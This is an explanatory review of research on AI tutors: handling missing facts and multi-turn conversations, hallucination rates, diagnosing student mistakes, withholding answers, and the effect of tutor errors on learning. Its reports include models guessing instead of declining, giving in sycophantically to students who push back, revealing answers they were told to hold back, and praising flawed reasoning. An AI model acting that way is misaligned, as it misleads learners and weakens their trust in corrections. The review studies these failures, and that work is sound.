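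A tutoring company can add such an instruction today, but it should also watch for the opposite failure, where the tutor annoys students by repeatedly asking for details it doesn't need. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a test on questions with images, measures both kinds of failure. About 45% of its questions are unanswerable, so a useless model that declined every question would still be right about 45% of the time.

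Declining is only half of what a student needs, because the tutor also has to ask for the right thing. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, removed one necessary fact from each problem and gave the model a list of questions it could ask. In their simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem asks how many are left:

eggs now = eggs at the start − eggs eaten

The model should ask how many eggs Janet had at the start. Asking how many she ate would be pointless because the problem already gives that number.

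| Model | School maths, in words | School maths, as equations | Logic | Planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 91.3% | 98.0% | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.3% | 94.7% | 30.1% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 96.7% | 27.4% | 24.5% |

Li, Kim and Wang then looked only at the logic problems that a model could solve once it had all the facts. This barely changed how often models chose the right question, and GPT-4o did so 27.4% of the time. So a model that can solve a problem may still be unable to tell what is missing from it.

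The low scores probably matter little for school homework, because the logic and planning problems had about 40 facts to keep track of on average, while the school problems had three or four. Even these models from 2024 and 2025 could pick the missing fact in a short word problem. But they picked it from a list, which was itself a hint that a question might be needed. A student's message contains no such list, so a model could fail to ask for a missing fact that it would have picked from one.

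### Questions that arrive in pieces

When a tutor does ask for a missing fact, it arrives in a later message, and models have trouble with conversations like this. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. It split each of 600 tasks that models normally receive in one message into several pieces. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

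One of their problems is about Jay, who wants to make 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. That is 8 an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs

60 / 12 = 5 hours

In the split version, the student may mention the melting last. A model that answers as soon as it has the target and the rate will calculate 60 / 20 = 3 hours, and will have to abandon that answer when it gets the last detail.

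Laban and colleagues found that scores fell by 39% on average when models received a task in pieces over several messages instead of in a single message. In school mathematics the fall was smaller but still large, from 91.7% to 70.7% for GPT-4.1 and from 90.2% to 64.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so the rewording did not explain the fall. In the longer conversations, models answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions, relied on their own earlier wrong answers, and lost track of what the user had said in the middle of the conversation.

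Most of the decline was in reliability. A model's score in its best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs on the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. A student who asked the same question twice could therefore get a good answer the first time and a bad one the second.

Later tests disagree about how much of this remains. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the experiment with newer models and found that the average loss had shrunk only from 39% to 33%. Chen and colleagues, who used the same kind of split versions, found an average fall from 91.7% to 55.4% across eight models. On the mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 95.1% to 65.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna from 95.1% to 76.7%.

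Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, report a much milder effect for GPT-5.5 on school mathematics. They separated three things that a user might do over a conversation, each of them twice:

| What the user did | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- |
| Gave everything in one message | 99.0% |
| Revealed facts late | 96.0% |
| Changed facts already given | 97.0% |
| Moved on to a related problem | 87.5% |
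| All of these | 80.5% |

A full-size model had little trouble when the only difficulty was that facts arrived late. The results may differ from those of the other tests because of the size of the models, how finely the researchers split the problems, or the scoring. For example, Chen and colleagues counted only the last reply, whereas Laban's original test ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better still.

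Moving on to a related problem is more worrying, because students do it all the time. Part (b) of a homework question often keeps some numbers from part (a) and replaces others, so the model has to keep track of which ones still apply. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in conversations where a user considered a change and rejected it. Accuracy was 8 points lower than in the same conversations without the change, and the new errors often contained the rejected number. Even two harmless clarifying questions lowered accuracy by more than 4 points.

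Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models can solve the split tasks but misjudge what the user wants. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) had small open models learn from their own answers to the complete question in *Found in Conversation*, and the models recovered 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. This supports the argument, because models that improve by learning from their own answers presumably already had the necessary ability.

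Until such training is common, the best remedy is to restate the whole question in one message. GPT-4o's average in Laban's test rose from 59.1% to 76.6% when the last message repeated everything the user had said, though it scored 93.0% when it received the complete task at the start. In the test by Tack and colleagues, restating the current request after a change of task raised GPT-5.5's score on database queries from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single message. When a conversation has gone wrong, the researchers advise asking the model to summarise all the requests and starting a new chat with that summary, according to The Decoder. A student should check the summary against the worksheet first, since it may include a wrong assumption from the old chat.

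### Guessing at facts

A model can also lack the knowledge to answer a complete question. *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, covers this case with 6,000 factual questions in six fields. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly.

In the autumn of 2026, this rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. It was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These large differences between leading models do not reflect how much knowledge each model has. The lowest rate on the company's list at one point that year was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably has little knowledge but nearly always declines to answer when it lacks the answer.

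To find out how often a model states something false, one needs its accuracy too. If a model answers a share a of the questions correctly and guesses at a share h of the rest, its share of false answers is

(1 − a) × h

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 65% of the questions. With a guessing rate of 59%, the first would be wrong on about 21% of all questions. With a rate of 4%, the second would be wrong on about 1.4% and would respond "I don't know" to nearly all the other questions it can't answer.

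Artificial Analysis (2025) blames the way most tests are scored. If a wrong answer costs nothing, a model should always guess. If a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, a guess that has a chance p of being right is worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average, so it pays only when p is above one half. AA-Omniscience's main score penalises wrong guesses for this reason, but a developer that trains its models to do well on ordinary exams has little incentive to discourage guessing.

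These rates measure recall of facts, so they give little direct evidence about tutoring. AA-Omniscience questions come from specialist academic and industry sources, while most school facts are ones every leading model knows. The rate is also calculated only over questions the model failed to answer correctly, so 59% does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 59% of a student's questions wrong. Knowing whether one remembers a date is a different skill from noticing that a triangle problem doesn't give the height. The benchmark is most relevant when a student asks about something obscure, such as a minor figure in local history, because a model with a high rate is likely to make something up.

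Companies also use "hallucination rate" for other measures. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% later the same day. It also changed the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. Such low rates are presumably based on all of a model's answers or statements, including the many easy ones, so they can't be compared with a rate based only on the questions a model failed.

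## Can models diagnose a student's mistake and help without giving the answer away?

By mid-2026, even fast, everyday models noticed nearly every mistake in a typed tutoring chat. They were worse at locating the mistakes, and nearly half of their replies left the student without a clear next step. Many also did too much of the problem for the student. It is hard to say how serious these weaknesses are now, because the tests use different standards for a good reply and few cover the newest models.

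### One wrong sum, three replies

Suppose a student writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The right answer is 5/6:

1/2 + 1/3 = 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6

Any current model can do this sum, but nothing in the calculation explains where 2/5 came from. To diagnose the mistake, a tutor has to work backwards from the student's answer to a method that produces it. The likely method here is adding the tops and adding the bottoms:

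(1 + 1) / (2 + 3) = 2/5

| Reply | What the student can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| "Not quite. Use sixths: 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6." | Copy the answer, and perhaps add tops and bottoms again next time |
| "You changed both fractions to sixths but forgot to change the tops." | Look for a step they never took |
| "Try your method on 1/2 + 1/2. What do you get?" | Get 2/4, notice that this is only a half, and start to doubt the method |

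The first reply only corrects the student. The second names the wrong misconception, which a tutor could have caught by checking it against the student's answer. A student who changed the denominators to 6 but left the numerators alone would have written 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/6, not 2/5. The third reply is a usable hint because it gives the student something to do without stating the answer.

The same wrong answer can also come from a more sensible idea. A footballer who scores 1 of 2 penalties and then 1 of 3 has scored 2 of 5, so adding the tops and bottoms is the right way to combine scores. A student who is thinking this way needs to see why adding amounts is different. Sometimes the tutor has to ask how the student got the answer before it can choose how to help.

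### Correcting is easier than finding

Nath, Bathina and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?*, compared how well models correct a solution with how well they find what is wrong with it. Their benchmark, FERMAT, contains 2,244 handwritten solutions to school mathematics problems. The team had GPT-4o insert typical mistakes into correct solutions, checked the results, and had 43 people copy them by hand and photograph them. In 340 solutions, the changes were harmless, such as a renamed variable, so a model that marked every solution wrong would do badly.

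Nine models tried to notice an error, say where it was, and write a corrected solution. These are the two best, working either straight from the photo or from their own transcription of it:

| Task | Gemini 1.5 Pro, photo | Gemini 1.5 Pro, transcription | GPT-4o, photo | GPT-4o, transcription |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice an error (chance is 50%) | 63% | 67% | 65% | 64% |
| Say where it is | 43% | 56% | 45% | 50% |
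| Correct the solution | 76% | 77% | 66% | 71% |

Both models were much better at correcting the error than at locating it, though Nath and colleagues had expected correction to be the hardest task. This is probably because a model can write a correct solution by solving the problem from scratch, without working out what the student did, as in the first reply in the fractions example. When the models had to notice, locate and correct the error in sequence, Gemini's success rate fell to 50%, mainly because it had already accepted many flawed solutions as correct.

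Both models date from 2024. *TutorGym* (2025) tested four models, also from 2024, on judging single steps inside existing tutoring programs. None of the four did better than chance at identifying incorrect steps. On one set of mathematics tutors, Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted 81% of the correct steps but caught only 25% of the incorrect ones, so it accepted most steps whether they were right or wrong.

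Newer models are clearly better at noticing mistakes. Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation*, had four commercial models reply to students in typed mathematics conversations, and trained a small model to judge the replies:

| Model | Notices the mistake | Locates it | Gives guidance | Leaves a clear next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
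| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 78% | 90% | 64% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Instant | 98% | 76% | 90% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99% | 78% | 91% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 73% | 86% | 47% |

One of the conversations illustrates the last column. A student has to find the next smallest digit in 3591 after 1, and says 9 because of its place in the number. Explaining the confusion and then giving the answer, 3, counts as guidance but leaves the student nothing to do. It is better to ask which of 3, 5 and 9 is smallest as a single number.

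### Good work that looks wrong

The first column of that table makes the models look better than they are. The conversations typically ended with a mistake or some confusion, so a tutor that objected to every student would have scored close to 100%. A fair test would also include correct work, some of it work the tutor doesn't expect.

In *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a test from 516 half-finished proofs in the logic-tutoring software of a university discrete mathematics course. The software allows only 15 rules, so a program could list every valid next step, and the team knew for certain whether a step was on the best route, valid but roundabout, or wrong. Seven models from 2024 and 2025 played the student by writing a next step for each proof, then gave feedback on those steps under three conditions, producing 10,836 pieces of feedback.

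The models were almost perfect at recognising the best steps, with scores of 94% to 99%. They did far worse on the other two kinds:

| Model | Rejected valid but roundabout steps | Accepted wrong steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 29% |
| o3 | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen3 32B | 55% | 28% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 6% |

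Gemini and DeepSeek accepted nearly every step, which leaves students' mistakes uncorrected. Llama rejected nearly every step except the best one, so it marked sound reasoning as wrong because it differed from the reference answer.

The near-perfect scores on the best steps are less impressive than they look, because the models received the expert's next step in every condition and could confirm a matching step without checking any logic. Giving them the full solution as well made almost no difference. Asking a model to review earlier feedback on the step didn't reliably help either, because the model often repeated the mistakes in that feedback.

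In one case, the proof stated that it is not true that G is false and B is true. The simulated student concluded that G and B are both true. If G means "it is raining" and B means "it is windy", the student went from "it is never windy without rain" to "it is raining and windy", overlooking the possibility that it is not windy. The feedback praised this mistaken step, beginning "Great job applying double negation here!"

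These error rates would probably be lower with real students. Each model apparently judged steps it had written itself, and a model may well repeat its own mistakes when it checks the work. The marking was also strict, since a true conclusion counted as wrong if the student credited it to the wrong rule. The paper seems hastily finished too, with placeholder letters in place of some statistics. Still, the difference between the best steps and the rest is very large, and it fits Lucy and colleagues' results on student error.

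Bad reasoning can also lead to a right answer. A student who cancels the 6s in 16/64 correctly gets 1/4. A tutor that only compares answers will praise this student, who will then presumably cancel the 6s in 26/63 and get 2/3, which is wrong. Imran and Bulathwela (2026) study this problem in AI tutors in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*.

### Stopping before the answer

A tutor who has correctly diagnosed a mistake still has to decide how much to say. *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, tests this along with several other skills. It contains 1,490 conversations in biology, physics, chemistry, statistics, calculus and computer science, mostly at high-school level, and 828 of them include an image, such as a photo of handwritten work. The conversations are split about equally between students who ask a follow-up question about an explanation,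 students who submit a wrong solution, and students who are stuck partway and need a hint.

Experts wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with 15,220 criteria in all, and Claude Sonnet 4 marked each criterion as met or not. Important criteria carry a weight of 5 and minor ones a weight of 1. Serious faults, such as revealing the answer to a student who needs a hint, carry −5. The score for a reply is

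(sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

One conversation is about the mean and standard deviation of study hours. Its criteria include +5 for explaining why one takes the square root of the variance, +1 for clear formatting such as headers, and −5 for revealing the answer, 2.74. If these were the only criteria, a well-formatted reply that explained the square root would score 6/6. If it also revealed the answer, it would score (6 − 5)/6, or 17%.

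Scale Labs' *TutorBench* leaderboard had 27 entries in late November 2026, including these:

| Model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Muse Spark | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 56.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.1% |

Apart from Muse Spark, the newer models hardly improved on those of mid-2025. GPT-5.2, which outscored every successful applicant to the University of Tokyo, scored slightly below GPT-5. So the large gains in solving problems didn't carry over to this test. Muse Spark comes from Meta, which also owns a large stake in Scale AI, so an independent rerun would be useful. The leaderboard has no scores for GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4.

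Srinivasa and colleagues kept a conversation only if at least three of five leading models scored below 50% on it, so a score of 55% doesn't mean that a model fails on nearly half of ordinary requests. The differences between skills are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66% at assessing a student's work but only 50% at giving a hint, while Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking scored 48% and 58%. A school that chose between these two models based only on how well they assess work would have picked the one that was worse at giving hints.

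Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MMTutorBench*, measured more directly whether models stop in time. They made 770 problems using frames from 292 YouTube mathematics videos, each frame taken just before an important step. A model had to explain the key idea, name the next operation and carry out only that step. Another model gave one point for each of six criteria: finding the idea, choosing the operation, carrying it out, stopping after that step, being brief and being coherent.

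| Tutor | Total, of 6 | Finds the key idea | Carries out the step | Stops there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts, 66 problems | 5.85 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.69 | 79% | 73% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 4.32 | 76% | 70% | 36% |
| o3 | 3.97 | 68% | 66% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 3.40 | 53% | 57% | 32% |

These are four of the 12 models. GPT-5 found the key idea about three quarters of the time but stopped after the step only about a third of the time, far less often than people did. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) cites similar evidence that models tend to combine several kinds of feedback in one reply, while human tutors make a single focused move.

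The gap between models and people on MMTutorBench is partly due to how the benchmark defines a good answer. The reference answers come from the teacher in the video, so a model that takes a slightly larger but reasonable step can be marked down. The models also had to guess what the student was stuck on. When Yang and colleagues added a question from the student, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 5.11. The video frames show the teacher's own working, which is presumably correct, so the benchmark tests whether models can help a student who is stuck, not one who has made a mistake.

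### When the student pushes back

A tutor may withhold the answer at first but reveal it later in the conversation. In longer conversations on MMTutorBench, GPT-5 stopped after the current step in 18% of its replies on the second turn and 9% on the third. When the student asked for a deeper justification, it never stopped there. Its grasp of the key idea improved slightly over the same turns, so it had not lost track of the mathematics. Teachers want students to keep asking why, but a student who does so here is given the rest of the solution. Some students also press for the answer on purpose, and Adak and colleagues argue that developers should separately test how models respond to this pressure.

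Agreeing with a wrong answer is worse than revealing a right one. The student who wrote 2/5 might reply, "But my teacher told us to add the tops and the bottoms." A model that gives in is sycophantic, meaning it tells users what they want to hear. *Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage*, an article from the Technical University of Munich, lists three situations to watch for: the student cites an authority, asks for reassurance, or uses advanced terms misleadingly. It recommends a separate failure rate for each kind of pressure, since a tutor can have a good overall score and still be unreliable when students argue with it.

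TutorBench and FERMAT don't supply such rates because a model replies only once to each student's work. The experiments in which models adopted a professor's supposed answer give only indirect evidence. They used multiple-choice questions and had no student to reassure, so they don't show how often a current tutor would accept a student's wrong answer about a fraction.

A useful test would also include students who are right to dispute the tutor, such as one who says "I think you misread my 3" when it did. If every student in the test were wrong, a tutor that never changed its answer would look perfect. The test should check whether the tutor rechecks the work, and whether it changes its answer because of the student's argument or only because the student insists.

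### Are the hints themselves correct?

A hint that holds back the answer can still mislead the student. In *The Promise and Limits of LLMs in Constructing Proofs and Hints*, Tithi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) generated hints for 1,050 situations that students had reached in a logic tutor. They used DeepSeek-V3, the best of four models at writing proofs. A program checked each hint, and 75% were correct. A hint failed if its logic was wrong, the student had already done the step, or the step relied on something the student hadn't yet derived.

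Accuracy fell from 87.9% at the first training level to 63.2% as the problems got harder. This drop matters for tutoring because students need more help with hard problems and are less able to spot a bad hint. Tithi and colleagues concluded that the hints weren't accurate enough to use in a tutoring system. They had left out reasoning models, which they considered too expensive for classrooms. Current models would probably do much better.

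Two experts also rated about a fifth of the explanations that came with the hints, on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Quality | Experts | Model grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the rules and fits the student's proof | 3.90 | 3.81 |
| Clear and free of clutter | 3.09 | 2.92 |
| Explains why this step | 2.24 | 2.39 |
| Explains how the step serves the larger goal | 1.66 | 2.47 |

The explanations described clearly what to do but were poor at explaining why. In the fractions example, such a hint might be "change both fractions to sixths", which is correct but doesn't address the belief that one can add the denominators. The score of 3.90 is hard to reconcile with an error rate of 25%, so the experts may have rated mostly correct hints.

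A tutoring company can use a program like the one that caught the bad hints to check a model's hints and discard any that fail. This is possible where software can check each step, as in logic and much of algebra. Yasir and colleagues similarly recommend having a conventional program judge the student's step and the model handle the conversation. These approaches work only if someone has written the program, and the program can't check whether a correct hint is helpful.

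### Do the scores reward good teaching?

Models mark most of these tests, so their marks need to match teachers' marks. On TutorBench, they match fairly well. In 250 conversations, experts agreed with one another at an average rate of 0.75, and the model judge's agreement with them was 0.78. But the criteria are narrow. Checking whether a reply contains "2.74", for example, takes little judgment.

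Model graders agree less with human graders on questions about teaching. The grader in the logic study greatly overrated how well the explanations connected a step to the larger goal, and its ratings barely correlated with the experts' (0.08). Al Hannan and colleagues' judge was very good at clear cases of noticing a mistake, but it counted 65% of the partial ones as full successes. It matched the human label only 70% of the time on whether a reply left a clear next step. Differences of a few points between models in their table therefore mean little.

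Two model judges can also agree with each other and still be wrong. On MMTutorBench, the scores from two judges had a correlation above 0.98, while the correlation with human experts was 0.725. The judges still differed on some criteria. One rated the replies of MiMo-VL-7B, a small open model, as suitably brief 34% of the time, and the other 59%.

Some rubrics reward style. The study-hours example gives a point for headers, but that is one point out of six. TutorBench also rewards complete replies, which matters more. The sample reply in that conversation asks whether the student's mean includes the 9-hour and 12-hour groups, which is a sensible place to start if the student left them out. Many teachers would wait for the student to fix the mean before discussing the square root, but a tutor who did so would lose five points.

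Students' own ratings are probably more easily swayed by style. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reviews earlier studies of model feedback and repeatedly finds that people like its tone and readability, while its correctness, completeness and practical advice fall short. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), 70 statistics students received model feedback on a mock exam. Most of it told them whether an answer was right and why. Praise and personal comments were the third most common kind, and advice on how students could monitor their own work was rare.

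A low score also doesn't show which part of the tutoring loop failed. One could find out by giving the model more help each time:

1. Send a photo of the student's work.
2. Send the same work as typed text. If the reply improves, the model had misread the photo.
3. Add the diagnosis, such as "this student adds the tops and the bottoms". If the reply improves now, the model had misdiagnosed the mistake.
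4. If the reply is still poor, the model is choosing the wrong help or putting it badly.

Nath and colleagues made the first comparison with four models, which located the error in 39% to 44% of handwritten solutions, 44% to 51% of printed ones and 59% to 66% of those in plain text. Misreading therefore explains between a third and a half of the failures, and the rest remained even when the solutions were in plain text. The models Yasir and colleagues tested worked from text, and even when they classified a step correctly, their feedback was often vague or told the student exactly what to do.

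### Tutor modes and training for teaching

Companies have tried to fix this with special modes. OpenAI's study mode, released in 2025, follows instructions the company wrote with teachers and education experts. It scored 46.9% on TutorBench, compared with 55.3% for ordinary GPT-5. Srinivasa and colleagues explain that study mode often gave a partial reply and ended with a question, and they accept that their test doesn't suit such replies. But even its complete replies met fewer criteria than ordinary GPT-5's.

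On MMTutorBench, study mode lost points for the opposite reason. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, it stopped after the current step in only 11% of cases, compared with 29% for GPT-4o alone, though the total scores were almost the same (3.15 and 3.21). The two tests used different underlying models and had different requirements, so both results may be accurate. They give no reason to assume that a study mode makes a model a better tutor, and because they are more than a year old, they can't show whether current versions do.

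Instructions don't change the underlying model, which developers have mostly trained to give complete, correct answers. Researchers are now training models to teach instead. According to Adak and colleagues, some reward a tutor when the student's next answer is likely to be right, and others when the whole conversation goes well. In one simulation, rewarding tutors for getting problems solved quickly made them give away more solutions, while rewarding stricter teaching meant fewer students finished. In an earlier study, training on tutoring transcripts made a model less accurate and worse at reasoning.

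Many tutors still don't keep track of what the student knows. Only 20 of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed included an explicit estimate of this, and 14 of those used it to choose what to do next.

Two projects from October 2026 address some of these problems. *Sherpa* (2026) trains models to adapt to what the student wants, and judges their replies by different criteria depending on the request. If the student asks for feedback, the tutor has to identify a specific part of the attempt as right, wrong or missing, and explain why. If the student asks to see a step, the tutor has to carry out exactly one and then stop. "The answer is 5/6" would fail in both cases. TutorBench's criteria can penalise a short reply for leaving out later steps, but these don't.

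*AdaTutor* (2026) uses simulated students with assigned misconceptions and a model that checks whether the students keep those misconceptions. A simulated student who adds fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms must keep doing so until the tutor gives a valid reason to stop. If the student converts the fractions to sixths unprompted, the model marks the response as unfaithful. This guards against simulated students who are too easy to teach, but a real student may keep the misconception even after a good explanation.

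Some evidence from real learners suggests that the choice of help matters more than a personal diagnosis. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), adding a model's explanation of each student's own errors to a generic explanation made no detectable difference to learning. A tutor that stepped in after every error and guided the student back to the right answer did improve learning of the practised skills, though students spent nearly twice as long practising.

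## What happens to a learner when the tutor is wrong?

Even a tutor that chooses its help well will sometimes make a mistake. In the main experiment on this, learners missed most of a chatbot's mistakes and did much worse on the affected problems. It is less clear how often they repeat those mistakes in later work.

### From a wrong message to a wrong belief

Suppose a student is stuck on −2x > 6 and the tutor writes, "Divide both sides by −2, so x > −3." Dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality sign, so the answer should be x < −3. The student could catch the mistake by testing x = 0, which satisfies x > −3 but not −2x > 6. But a student who has never learned the rule has no particular reason to check. If they believe the tutor, they will get the worksheet question wrong, and if they also remember the method, they will make the same mistake on −3x > 12 in the exam.

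An arithmetic slip would do less damage. If the tutor had written x < −4, the student would get one answer wrong but still see the right method. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* similarly distinguishes errors that are easy to notice, such as the birds and fishes the model invented in its feedback on a question about dogs and cats, from convincing but wrong explanations. Such explanations are likely to do more lasting harm, according to the paper, though it did not measure this.

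The first two steps, making the mistake and missing it, give a simple product:

harm rate = error rate per message × share of errors not caught

If 2% of messages are wrong and the student fails to notice 85% of those errors, the harm rate is 1.7%, or 17 in every 1,000 messages. This is an upper limit on lasting harm, because students forget some of the errors they believe.

If the student became twice as good at catching mistakes, the harm rate would fall only to 1.4%. Halving the model's error rate would lower the harm rate to 0.85%, provided the remaining mistakes were no harder to catch. They may well be harder, because many of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined were off by one or had a single wrong element.

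Some current products make mistakes far more than 2% of the time. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) examined how Gemini helped children with Scratch, a language in which they build programs from blocks. In 1,170 classroom cases, Gemini reported a nonexistent mistake in 48 and missed a real one in 371, which is two thirds of the 555 cases that contained a mistake. In one case, it described incorrectly nested blocks as correct. This kind of error is especially hard for a learner to catch because it agrees with what they already think.

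A tutor can support students well and still make mistakes. *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, 2025) found high-quality support in 90% of tutoring dialogues with older models, but only 56.6% of the dialogues were entirely correct.

### How many learners notice?

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a statistics chatbot and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, used the chatbot as they liked while working through practice problems, and also had an online textbook and search engines. Each reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers offered a small bonus for using it.

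Learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none.

Some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the low scores suggest most missed it. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, though probably not by enough to explain a gap of more than 30 points. The scores come from practice rather than a later exam. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered learners' confidence in their own ability, so students may blame themselves for the chatbot's mistakes.

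People who knew less about the subject had larger drops in their scores, as did women. Many participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. That doesn't work for someone who knows little or has the wrong idea. The student with the inequality, for example, would notice no conflict.

People spot mistakes much better when their task is to judge the answer. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four physics solutions by GPT-5.1, two of them wrong. The students accepted the wrong ones only 7.9% of the time, but they had studied the subject and were asked directly whether each solution was correct. Helal, Holthaus and colleagues found that most of 77 primary school pupils could tell a ChatGPT-powered robot's right mathematics answers from its wrong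 ones. So learners can often catch mistakes when they look for them, at least in familiar material, but a student trying to finish a worksheet usually doesn't check for them.

Looking for mistakes everywhere has a cost. The engineering students also rejected 21.1% of the correct solutions. If a student judged a tutor's messages at these rates, and 2% of the messages were wrong, this would happen over 1,000 messages:

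| | Messages | Rejected by the student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 20 | 18 |
| Right | 980 | 207 |

More than nine in ten of the student's doubts would be mistaken, so general suspicion is a poor defence against a fairly accurate tutor's errors. Quick checks, such as putting a number back into the inequality, are much better because they also show when the tutor is right.

The two studies had conflicting results on experience with AI. Li's team found that people who had used chatbots less were less likely to report errors, while Deutsch and Oca found that students who used AI more judged fewer solutions correctly (a correlation of −0.36). The second result is weak because it comes from only 38 students and four solutions.

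### A trial with a chatbot that was often wrong

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) tested two tutors based on GPT-4 at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without help. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem.

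The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions during practice. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which received the correct solution to each problem, a list of common mistakes supplied by the teachers, and instructions to give hints without the full solution.

These are the average scores for students without AI, and the estimated scores for the other two groups, from the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*:

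| | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.2 SD. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam scores. Students who used GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor mistakenly thought it had improved their exam scores.

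The researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was correct in 51% of its replies, used a faulty method in 42%, and made an arithmetic error in 8%.

GPT Base's errors could have misled students, or students could have relied on the chatbot too heavily to learn much from practising. Comparing GPT Base with GPT Tutor can't separate these explanations, because GPT Tutor reduced both errors and overreliance. Instead, Bastani and colleagues checked whether students did worse on an exam problem when GPT Base was often wrong about the matching practice problem.

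The chatbot's errors greatly affected students' scores during practice. Compared with having no AI, using GPT Base raised scores by an estimated 36 points on a problem it always got right and lowered them by about 9 points on a problem where it always used a faulty method. On the matching exam problem, faulty methods lowered scores by only about 3 further points, which could easily be chance. Arithmetic errors lowered them by about 10 points, though the evidence for this is weak.

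The researchers concluded that over-reliance was the main cause. Two of their other findings suggest that students copied. Students most often just asked GPT Base for the answer, and its arithmetic slips hurt practice scores about as much as its faulty methods did, although students who read the solutions should have caught more of the slips.

This conclusion is probably right, but the trial does not show that errors are harmless. One can multiply each estimated exam loss by how often GPT Base made that kind of error, and add the 3.5 points that students lost even on problems it always got right:

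3.5 + (0.42 × 2.9) + (0.08 × 9.9) ≈ 5.5 points

This is close to the total exam loss of 5.4 points. On these figures, roughly a third of the harm came from the chatbot's errors, and the rest would have happened even if it had always been right. This split is very uncertain because none of the three estimates is precise. For a problem where the method was always faulty, the data are compatible with no extra exam loss or with a loss of up to about 11 points.

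Copying may even have limited the damage from errors. A student who copies "x > −3" without reading the steps learns neither the right rule nor the wrong one. If so, explanations with errors could do more lasting harm to students who read them carefully, as teachers want them to.

A current model would avoid most of the errors on these problems, but that would not stop students from copying.

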